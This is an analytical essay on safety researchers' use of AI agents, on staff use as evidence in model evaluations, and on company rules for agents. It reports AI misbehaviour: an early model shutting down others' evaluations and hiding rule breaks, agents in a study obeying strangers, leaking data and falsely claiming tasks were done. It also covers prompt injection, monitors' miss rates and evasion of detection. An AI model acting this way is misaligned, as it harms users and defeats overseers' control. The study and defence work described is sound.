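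Skill at spotting suspicious emails transfers poorly to agents. A specialist who opens a stranger's email can notice an odd address and stop, but if an agent opens it, the model has to detect the problem. The specialist's knowledge is more useful earlier, when deciding which accounts the agent can reach and whether it can send anything out. A researcher who claims to know when an unrestricted agent is safe should therefore be able to point to a feature of the setup, since being able to spot an attack is a much weaker defence when the researcher isn't reading the mail.

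### Pressure from work

Climate researchers tell the public to cut emissions, and many of them fly to conferences. *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 1,408 researchers from many countries and disciplines. The 219 respondents for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work typically took five work flights a year, compared with four for the roughly 830 whose work did not involve it. Both groups took about three personal flights a year.

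Fieldwork explained some of the difference, since 65% of the climate group did it, compared with 41% of the others. But climate researchers still flew more after Whitmarsh and colleagues controlled for fieldwork, seniority and location. The best predictors of work flights were being a professor (coefficient 0.42) and taking many personal flights (0.36). Worry about climate change had a coefficient of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, so one could infer almost nothing about how worried these researchers were from how often they flew.

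The climate group did act on its concern in other ways. In the previous year, 29% had skipped a work trip because of its emissions, compared with 5% of the others, and 38% had deliberately travelled by another means, compared with 17%. They were also more likely to pay for carbon offsets. Someone can fly more than average and still fly less than they would if they weren't worried, so the trips a person turned down are better evidence of concern than the number they took. The same is probably true of the permissions a safety researcher refuses to give an agent.

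Structural pressure best explains the flying. Researchers said that flights were convenient and helped them build professional networks, and the two groups' reasons didn't differ. In a second study, Whitmarsh and colleagues gave each of 362 researchers one of three texts. Information about the impact of flying increased their intention to fly less and their support for policies to reduce flying, especially among people who already cared about the environment. Feelings of obligation predicted willingness to fly less, but circumstances such as location better predicted how much people actually flew.

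The pressure to fly may be partly imaginary. Whitmarsh and colleagues cite research that found little objective evidence that flying helps an academic career, although many academics consider it essential. Their own data are limited because only 14% of the people they contacted took part in the main survey and all flights were self-reported.

Doctors show a similar pattern when a precaution takes time. According to *Medical screening tests and vaccination among hospital-based physicians in Israel*, most doctors believed that screening tests worked, but no more than half had taken them, most often because they lacked time. In *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers*, a survey of 390 health workers in China, only 27% had been vaccinated against flu in the previous year. Of the 90 who had never had the vaccine, 57% said they forgot and 14%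 said they thought it was ineffective. A busy researcher may likewise keep postponing the afternoon it takes to set up a sandbox, so a missing sandbox needn't mean that they judged it unnecessary.

An AI safety researcher whose colleagues all use agents is under pressure to use them too, much as a climate scientist is under pressure to fly. A researcher who works by hand may publish less, and the rest of the field will use agents anyway. But a climate scientist in Australia who wants to attend a meeting in Europe has few options between flying and staying at home, whereas an AI safety researcher can restrict what an agent can access and still keep most of its benefit. This pressure is therefore a better excuse for using an agent than for leaving its access unrestricted.

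The harms differ too. A flight's emissions are nearly certain, and their effects are spread across the whole world. An agent will probably do no damage on a given day, but if it does, the victims may be a few people the researcher knows. A climate scientist's decision to fly can't show how likely they think harm is, because they already know the plane will emit carbon dioxide, whereas running an agent is at least partly a bet that nothing will go wrong.

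### Trained people on familiar ground

Avalanche accidents are better evidence of misjudgement, because the people who take the risk can die from it. *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2004) examines why intelligent people with avalanche training could see an obvious hazard and behave as if it weren't there. It uses records of 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003, and considers six mental shortcuts that work well in daily life but can mislead people on a dangerous slope. These include familiarity, the wish to stick to an earlier decision, and the "expert halo", or trust in a leader who seems to know best.

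Familiarity mattered most for people with a lot of training, who took more risk on slopes they knew than on slopes they didn't. Knowing a slope helps, because a skier learns where the steep parts are and where to shelter. But the snow changes with every storm, and a slope that was stable on 20 visits can slide on the next. Training should have taught these skiers to check the snow each time, but a good record on that slope apparently made the check seem unnecessary.

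McCammon had found another limit to training in an earlier study of 344 accidents, *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*. Victims with more training took less risk overall because they took better precautions, but they exposed themselves to no less hazard. An agent user would be doing the same by keeping excellent backups but still connecting every account, since backups help after a deletion but not after a leak.

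Both studies cover only trips that ended in an accident, so they can't show how many trained skiers visited familiar slopes and came home safely, or whether trained skiers were safer than untrained ones per day on the snow. Trained people made up over a third of victims, but they may also spend far more time in avalanche terrain. Still, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar terrain among trained victims is harder to explain by private information alone, because they were caught on slopes they knew well.

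Summer Yue's experience fits this pattern, since weeks of success on a small inbox gave her confidence about a larger one. The comparison with skiers is weaker in two respects. First, skiers risk their lives, so they have far more reason to be careful than someone who might lose old newsletters. If skiers still misjudge the danger, high stakes aren't enough to keep people alert. Second, avalanches involve no attacker, whereas someone may target a researcher's agent precisely because the researcher has come to trust it, so familiarity could increase the danger as well as hide it.

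### How a warning sign becomes normal

A skier's overconfidence can be confined to one person or group. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can come to accept a danger, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Her example was NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After some early flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged them, which the design didn't allow for. They studied the damage, concluded that the seals had enough margin to survive it, and approved the next flight. After that shuttle returned safely, engineers came to expect similar damage instead of seeing it as a warning, and they judged slightly worse damage against this new standard. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts how officials kept approving flights despite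 the known problem. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals, but managers went ahead. The shuttle was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

The shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the 95% confidence limit explained earlier, that record excludes only failure rates above about 12% per flight, so it couldn't show that the seals were safe. The damaged O-rings were better evidence than the safe landings, because they showed how close some of those flights might have come to disaster.

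In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the flights mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed that the risk was acceptable. In Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments, people felt safer although the calculated risk stayed the same, whereas at NASA the official assessment changed as well. If safety researchers had normalised the dangers of agents as NASA normalised those of its flights, their warnings would soften as their use became bolder, leaving little gap between their words and actions. A researcher who runs an unrestricted agent and still calls it dangerous therefore hasn't fully normalised the risk, though a field that quietly stops issuing the warning may have.

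In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were repeating NASA's mistake by confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the main steps of his argument. A language model won't follow instructions consistently, because its output is partly random and may be hostile if an attacker has planted text in what the model reads. Companies nevertheless let this output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, and because "it worked last time", they relax their guard or drop human oversight.

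Willison had worried about the same thing for some time, and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm and made headlines.

Rehberger is right that a lack of incidents doesn't prove a system is safe, and in some ways risk is harder to judge with agents than it was with the shuttle. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and measure the damage, but a planted instruction that an agent happens to ignore usually leaves nothing to inspect. Attackers also respond to opportunity, so a company could go a year without a successful attack because few people had connected their bank accounts yet, and the same software could become a target once millions had.

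But not every reduction in oversight is normalisation. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code after testing it against human reviewers, who missed most of the planted dangerous commands. Replacing a check that rarely works with a better one is an improvement, even though people approve fewer actions themselves. The test used a fixed set of commands, whereas a real attacker can study a classifier and adapt, but it is still much better evidence than "nothing has happened so far". Judging whether Rehberger's charge fits a particular company would require knowing what the company measured before it relaxed a rule, and what result would have made it keep the rule.

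The charge can also apply to researchers as a group. When Sam Altman gave Codex full access to his computer, he expected that other users were doing the same. If each researcher takes colleagues' uneventful use as a sign that the practice is safe, the practice can become normal without anyone examining the danger. McCammon's expert halo could make this worse, because people outside the field may copy a safety researcher's setup, assuming the researcher has checked it.

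### Telling the causes apart

These comparisons suggest some signs to look for when a safety researcher's use of an agent doesn't match their advice:

| Cause | Clearest comparison | Likely sign in a researcher who uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Better private information | Security specialists who open strangers' attachments | Can name the protection that makes the setup safe, and would recommend it to an equally skilled colleague |
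| Different values | Doctors who choose a treatment for themselves | Gives the same odds of harm for everyone's agent, but minds the loss less when it is their own |
| Structural pressure | Climate researchers who fly to conferences | Restricts the agent when work allows, and would support a rule that applied to everyone |
| Misjudgement | Trained skiers on slopes they know | Keeps the same settings when the model, the task or the data changes |

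Experts' support for a common rule helps show whether they take a risk because of pressure or because they doubt the danger. Whitmarsh and colleagues found that climate researchers were more likely than others to say that a university-wide policy on travel emissions would encourage them to fly less. A person who thought flying was harmless would have little reason to want such a policy. Likewise, a researcher who uses an unrestricted agent but would welcome a laboratory-wide ban probably believes the agent is dangerous but doesn't want to be the only one who works slowly.

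Among the public cases, Yue's is the clearest example of misjudgement. Buck Shlegeris, who let an agent carry on because he was amused, seems to have placed little value on keeping his desktop intact. Willison could name his protection, a container. Altman is harder to place. He runs his company, so no employer made him give Codex full access, and he didn't claim to know that it was safe. He seems to have tired of the restrictions, which makes him more like a health worker who never gets round to the flu vaccine than any of the examples in the table.

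Several causes can also act at once. A researcher might start using an agent because of a deadline, restrict it sensibly at first, and then stop checking the restrictions after months without trouble. If asked to explain the setup, they would probably mention the restrictions, because private information is the most flattering of the four explanations. This is a reason to ask for details that someone else can check.

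### What inconsistency costs the adviser

When experts don't follow their own advice, the public may trust them less, whatever the reason. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) tested this with two large online surveys. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. The researcher's own carbon footprint varied between descriptions. Participants then rated how credible the researcher was and how likely they themselves were to follow the advice.

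Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect* reports that participants found climate researchers less credible if they used more energy at home. It describes "huge differences" in credibility, which strongly affected whether participants intended to save energy themselves. Participants cared more about a researcher's home energy use than about flying, although flying contributes much more to a researcher's carbon footprint. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) quotes Shahzeen Attari's conclusion that climate researchers, including the three who ran the study, need to make strong efforts to reduce their own footprints.

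The same team later found that a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduced public support for the policies they advocated, but that researchers who had since cut their emissions lost much less credibility.

The surveys measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. They also asked about imaginary researchers, and the researchers' carbon footprint was one of the few things participants knew about them. In real life, people may never learn how an adviser lives, or may have other reasons to trust the adviser. But the effect doesn't seem confined to surveys. Whitmarsh and colleagues cite research in which people justified their own flying by pointing out that prominent figures hadn't cut theirs, and took this as a sign that the problem wasn't serious.

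Safety researchers who warn about agents probably face a similar penalty, and it may not depend much on how much harm they could do. If people judge climate scientists more by their heating than by their flights, they may judge a safety researcher more by a deleted inbox than by a leaked credential that could expose a whole company. A deleted inbox is easy to picture, and people get the joke about the alignment director who lost hers without any explanation. People could also discount warnings that the researcher's conduct doesn't contradict. For example, someone who hears that an expert on misaligned AI lets an agent read their mail may conclude that misaligned AI is nothing to worry about.

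Yet giving up agents could also damage researchers' credibility. A researcher who has never used an agent may miss how it fails and may seem out of touch to the engineers who most need the warning, whereas climate scientists don't need to fly to understand climate change. Security specialists who experiment with OpenClaw on a separate computer learn about the risk without imposing it on other people. Most researchers should probably use agents within limits they would recommend to others, and publish those limits. If their own setup is riskier than their advice, they should explain why before a journalist reports it. Yue's admission of a "rookie mistake" may have helped her for the same reason that reform helped the climate researchers, if people believe she changed her habits.

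Nobody seems to have tested this with AI. An experiment could show everyone the same warning about giving agents access to email, but tell different groups that its author avoids agents, runs one in a sandbox, runs one without restrictions, or ran one without restrictions but stopped after an accident. It should then measure which permissions participants give their own agents, because people might rate the warning as less credible in a questionnaire but still become more careful with their email after reading it.

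## Staff use as evidence in evaluations of AI systems

People who work with agents every day see failures that outsiders can't, and AI companies now use what their staff see to judge how dangerous a new model is. Anthropic, which publishes a good deal about how it does this, has built tests from mistakes that agents made in employees' sessions and has cited employees' opinions as evidence of what its models can't yet do. Recorded mistakes are much better evidence than opinions, including when a safety researcher uses an agent at home.

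### What daily use finds

Anthropic could compare prepared tests with daily use in early 2026, when it gave its staff a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Before employees could run the model as an agent, specialists tested it for 24 hours. They put it through simulated scenarios, replayed a week of real staff requests and tried to get it to steal company secrets. They found no sign that it had coherent goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. But in the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic concedes that these tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model and an automated system was monitoring their sessions.

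Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. In another, it posted code it had prepared for an employee on a public web page, which the employee hadn't wanted.

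A test designer could write either scenario in an afternoon, but would have to think of it first. The first one combines a server that several people share with a shortcut that affects all of them, and real work produces such combinations without anyone planning them.

Real work also produces very long sessions, which are hard to simulate in Anthropic's automated tests, where an AI plays the user. The company says the 24-hour test also failed because the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a great many transcripts to see one, and because a small group of testers couldn't match the variety of what staff do. It adds that the deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

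Another advantage of daily use is that it gives a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite that the model was considering whether it was in a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so good results from those transcripts are hard to interpret.

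### What daily use misses

Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At that rate, someone who ran 2,000 sessions a year would wait at least 500 years, on average, to encounter one, and might not notice it. Monitoring found these cases because it covered the whole company, while individual staff saw only their own sessions.

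Staff aren't typical users, either. They understand the systems better than novices do, and their employer protects them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports fewer reckless actions than with some earlier models. The company attributes this partly to better alignment and partly to stronger internal controls on destructive commands. Someone who runs the same model on a home laptop doesn't have those controls, so a good record among staff may not hold for other users.

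Daily use is an even worse guide to how well a model resists attacks, because files from colleagues rarely contain malicious instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extra safeguards on, 12.8% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test, harsher than the attacks it expects in practice. Still, an engineer could use the model for months without seeing any sign of the weakness.

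A model might also behave well only around its developer's staff, or only when it expects someone to be watching. Staff use would be a poor way to discover this, because Anthropic monitors its employees' sessions and many of those sessions involve the company's own code. The company's monitoring has found no long-term strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models get better at avoiding detection, a clean monitoring record becomes weaker evidence of good behavior.

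### Turning staff incidents into tests

Anthropic kept an internal log of agent misbehaviour and also used staff sessions to evaluate auto mode. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

The 17% estimate is very imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. If auto mode really missed 30% of such actions, it would miss nine or fewer out of 52 only about 2.5% of the time, and nine or more misses would be about as unlikely if the true rate were 8%. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, and nearly 1,400 to estimate it to within two.

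The 0.4% figure is much more precise. It represents about 40 wrongly blocked actions, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because actions from the same session tend to be similar.

Real overeager actions are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it. Artificial cases are far easier to produce. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. This estimate is much more precise than the one from real overeager actions, but the attempts involved a different kind of harm and none of them happened in anyone's work.

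Collecting more real cases in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the set representative, because it includes only actions that someone objected to. In Anthropic's August experiment, testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so employees may have approved many overeager actions that nobody flagged. If those actions are also harder for auto mode to detect, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. But auto mode could miss them at about the same rate if employees approved them only because they were tired.

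The two rates also don't show how many accidents to expect, because that depends on how often agents overstep. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, ten would be overeager, and auto mode would catch about eight of them, miss about two and block 40 harmless actions. If only one action in 100,000 is overeager, there would be ten in a million actions, and auto mode would still miss about two but block 4,000 harmless actions. Anthropic can't use 52 hand-picked cases to tell which situation is closer to the truth unless it also knows how many sessions it searched and how thoroughly.

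Anthropic also uses staff incidents as starting points for simulated tests of later models. This makes the tests more realistic but introduces a bias, which the company acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card. A new model that behaves just as badly as the old one, but in different situations, will look safer. The company has to keep adding new incidents to avoid judging each model only by its predecessors' mistakes.

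### Staff opinion in system cards

Anthropic watches for the danger of a model that could replace its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress by automating their work. Very fast progress in fields such as AI or weapons development could threaten international security. The company used to rule out such a model with automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do a researcher's job. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had exceeded the best human performance on all of these tasks, so they could no longer be used this way. Anthropic has therefore relied more on what its staff think.

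| Model | Staff who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools? | 11 said this was unlikely; 5 gave other answers at first |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer? | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months' work on its tools |
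| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 130 | How much more productive are you with it than with no AI? | About four times, on average |

The Opus 4.6 survey drew the most criticism. Initially, 11 of the 16 respondents answered "unlikely". Anthropic spoke to the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but thought the process looked flimsy, citing the low initial count and the potential for groupthink and social pressure.

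The research group METR reviewed the evidence at Anthropic's invitation and gave a more detailed critique. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who each thought it was 1%. The survey also told staff that it was a main input into deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

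The follow-up conversations were also a problem, because Anthropic had them only with people whose answers suggested more risk. Some of the 11 others may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic gave them no chance to revise their answers, so the conversations could only make the model look less capable. METR learned that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

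Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations for Mythos Preview, though it suspected that they would have lowered the numbers again. One "yes" among 18 answers is compatible with 0.1% to 27% of similar staff holding that view. A bigger survey would narrow this range, but it might not bring the company much closer to the truth about the model. The respondents work for the same employer and hear about the same successes, so hundreds of them could easily make the same mistake.

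Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the survey behind the fourfold productivity figure and for not making clear what "productivity" meant. The figure might mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or only that staff would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI. The first would be far more valuable, since some of last week's tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Anthropic found that 8.6% of its own staff's Claude Code tasks were small fixes of a kind that people say they would normally put off.

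In Redwood's rough model, research progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. If everyone worked four times as fast, research would speed up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dangerous. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, but in Redwood's model productivity would only have to rise to about 5.3 times its original level. Redwood thought the true gain was nearer 1.55 times and wanted a third party to conduct surveys of staff productivity.

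Anthropic had its own evidence that first impressions tend to be too favorable. In the early weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each one and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

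Anthropic still relied on its staff's daily use in September, when it named this as the most significant factor in concluding that Mythos 5.1 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Staff had seen the model state guesses as facts, exaggerate how complete its work was and ignore important instructions.

Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, built from real problems that its engineers solved. The model gets the code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that the test may have understated Mythos 5.1's ability, perhaps because the model tended to investigate for less time. That is plausible, but without a separate measurement it's hard to know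 whether the test or the impression is wrong.

### Checking self-reports against a trial

In METR's 2025 trial, software developers thought that AI tools had saved them time, but the tools had slowed them down. Their estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points. METR could measure this because the developers submitted each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Otherwise, they might have used AI only for the tasks it suited.

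METR (2026) later repeated the trial with newer tools:

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

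Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these results suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, each of which would have counted as a 90% saving. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

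These problems make it hard to say how much time AI saves developers today, and nobody has shown that developers have become better at judging it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of these questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident both were exaggerating.

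METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the trial may have led them to correct their estimates, perhaps too far. Knowing about a bias seems to have changed what people reported, so safety researchers who have studied how users misjudge agents may give different answers from other experts. One weakness of the survey is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

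Records of staff use can still overstate productivity gains. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. The analyst treated these figures as a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

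If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, as participants did in METR's trial, their judgment, based on daily use, that it can't replace them is more credible, not less. But they may also be biased against saying that it can, because a "yes" would imply that their junior colleagues' jobs, and perhaps their own, were at risk, and could delay a release. The trial didn't measure that bias.

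### A structured trial of agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) showed with OpenClaw that safety can also be studied more systematically. In this Bau Lab study, an agent disabled its own email to protect a secret. The study took place in February 2026, the same month that Summer Yue lost control of her inbox.

The researchers set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, away from anyone's personal files. Each agent had an owner, email, a chat channel and long-term memory, and could run any command on its own machine. The agents first sent greetings to members of the laboratory. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers then used the agents normally or tried to break them, for example by impersonating someone or pressuring an agent.

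Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, which include agents obeying people who weren't their owners, disclosing sensitive information, taking destructive actions and passing unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. An ordinary user who trusted that report would have remembered the session as a success, so personal experience can mislead people even about whether an agent did its job.

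The trial has advantages over an anecdote. Yue's posts leave it unclear why her agent kept deleting after she told it to stop, whereas Shapira and colleagues published logs that other people can check. Shapira and colleagues also included attackers, who are mostly missing from staff use, and reported some attacks that failed.

The trial wasn't meant to measure how often agents fail. A single example can prove that a weakness exists, but twenty volunteers looking for failures will find far more of them than twenty people using agents to sort their email. The researchers also departed from OpenClaw's security advice by letting several people talk to each agent. A careful owner with sole access could face much less risk, though anyone could still reach an agent that reads the owner's email.

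### A protocol for personal use

A researcher's own use would be much better evidence if it came with predictions and complete records. For example, 50 people could agree to use agents for three months under common rules. Before starting, each would write down what their agent can access, which harms they expect, and how often they expect them. One person might predict that 2% of sessions will include an unwanted action that takes work to repair, or about six sessions in 300. If there were 15, the prediction would look much too low, because a true rate of 2% would produce 15 or more only about 0.1% of the time. Written predictions would also prevent people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the trouble.

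Software would count every session, including dull and abandoned ones. Otherwise participants might leave out sessions without meaning to deceive anyone, much as METR's developers held back tasks. Complete records also let people look back for a failure they hadn't known about. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its isolated environment in one of thousands of trials. The tester then searched earlier records and found that a previous model had done the same thing.

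The log would have to include near misses and record whether a safeguard or luck prevented the damage. Users won't notice every near miss, so two reviewers could search the same sessions independently to estimate how many there were. If one finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's cases. If the second reviewer also found half of all near misses, there were about 60 in total, and both reviewers missed about ten. If both tend to overlook the same subtle cases, the true number is higher.

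The study should include novices and people outside AI companies, and it should report each group's results separately. Hired attackers could target copies of the participants' setups that contain no real data. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 sessions without a serious failure, or 60 from each of 50 participants, to rule out a serious failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. That assumes all the sessions carry a similar risk, so mixing novices with experts would weaken the conclusion.

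The reviewers shouldn't have built the product or have a stake in its sales, and they should be free to publish what they find. METR's review of Anthropic's evidence fell short of this because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR hopes to limit such powers in future.

This would take a lot of time. If the two reviewers each read 300 of the 3,000 sessions, at half an hour per session, they would spend 300 hours in total. Participants would also have to keep records of work they wanted to delegate to an agent.

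The results could soon be out of date. Anthropic published the cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 less than five months apart, so a three-month study might describe a model that many people had already stopped using. The study's log could still provide test cases for the next model, and the predictions would show whether researchers tend to underestimate risk, a tendency that may change more slowly than the software. Recording could also change behaviour. People who expect a reviewer to read their sessions may check permission prompts more carefully than usual, so the study could understate the risk of ordinary use.

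Privacy is the hardest problem, particularly for mailboxes. Participants can agree to let reviewers read the logs, but the people who wrote the emails haven't agreed, and a central store of sessions would attract thieves. The software could record only the type of each action, the permission it used and whether anyone reversed it, but then reviewers would see that an agent deleted 40 messages without seeing whether the user wanted them deleted. As a compromise, participants might keep full logs on their own machines and show reviewers a random sample with names removed. Some would also remove the embarrassing parts, and people with the most sensitive mail would probably refuse to take part, so the study would have the least data on the mailboxes where a leak would do the most harm.

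## Company rules for staff use of agents

In February 2026, the same month Summer Yue lost control of the agent in her inbox, WIRED reported that a Meta executive had warned his team they could be fired for putting OpenClaw on their regular work laptops. The executive, who spoke anonymously, thought the software was unpredictable and could leak private data from an otherwise secure system. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the report at length. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated summary, describes a company-wide ban at Meta, but the executive spoke only of his own team.

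Meta was also pressing its staff to use more AI. The Information reported that it had officially tied employees' performance to their AI use, while companies such as Microsoft only encouraged it. An employer can consistently ban some agents while promoting AI use, because it can monitor an agent it has approved but not one an employee has downloaded. Still, if employees are appraised on their AI use and find the approved agent slow, they have a reason to try a banned one at home. The pressure also makes agent use at work very weak evidence of what an employee thinks about the risk.

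### What a ban covers

Jason Grad, chief executive of the internet proxy company Massive, warned his 20 employees on January 26 to keep the agent off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. The Meta executive's order, as reported, mentioned only laptops. The difference matters when an employee runs the agent on their own computer:

| Where the agent runs | What it can read | Does "off work laptops" forbid it? | Does "off company hardware and work-linked accounts" forbid it? |
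|---|---|---|---|
| Work laptop | Work email | Yes | Yes |
| Work laptop | Personal email | Yes | Yes |
| Home computer | Work email | No | Yes |
| Home computer | Personal email that contains work documents | No | No |

Neither rule stops an agent on a home computer from reading work documents in a personal mailbox. Many personal mailboxes contain them, because people forward drafts to themselves and colleagues write to the wrong address. Yue's agent read personal email on a Mac Mini, so neither rule would have forbidden it unless Meta owned the computer.

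A company could instead forbid employees to let unapproved agents read work material on any device or account. But it couldn't enforce this without inspecting employees' own computers, and most employees would reasonably object. It would have to rely on employees to follow the rule themselves, and few people know everything in their mailbox.

Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, banned OpenClaw and then relaxed the ban. When an employee mentioned OpenClaw in a company chat on January 29, the president quickly replied that its use was strictly banned. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' credit card details. He was also scared that OpenClaw was good at cleaning up some of its actions. A week later he let Valere's research team run it on an employee's old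 computer to look for flaws and fixes. The researchers advised limiting who can give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel, and wrote that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone gave a team 60 days to investigate further, and planned to give up on OpenClaw if they couldn't secure it in a reasonable time.

Banning OpenClaw and then testing it, as Valere did, seems better than a permanent ban or no ban. The ban protected clients while nobody at Valere understood the software, and the trial taught the company about it without putting client data at risk. OpenAI, which hired OpenClaw's creator, now runs similar persistent agents. It uses a sandbox, automatic review of actions, an identity for the agent and records of the agent's behaviour.

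### Settings that employees can't override

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it controls its employees' use of Codex. The company wants Codex to do routine work without interruption and to stop for review before doing anything risky.

The published settings allow Codex two sandbox modes. In one, it can only read files, and in the other it can also write to its workspace. Administrators set these requirements, and employees can't override them. On a computer with these settings, Sam Altman couldn't have given Codex the full access he described in January.

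Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Codex can reach expected websites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach those OpenAI has blocked, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Separate rules cover individual commands. For example, Codex can view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, while OpenAI can block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

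OpenAI also logs employees' requests to Codex, their approval decisions, the results of the agent's actions and its attempts to reach the network. If security software detects something unusual on a computer, an AI system uses these logs to work out what the employee wanted. Its analysis goes to the security team, which has to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real security problems.

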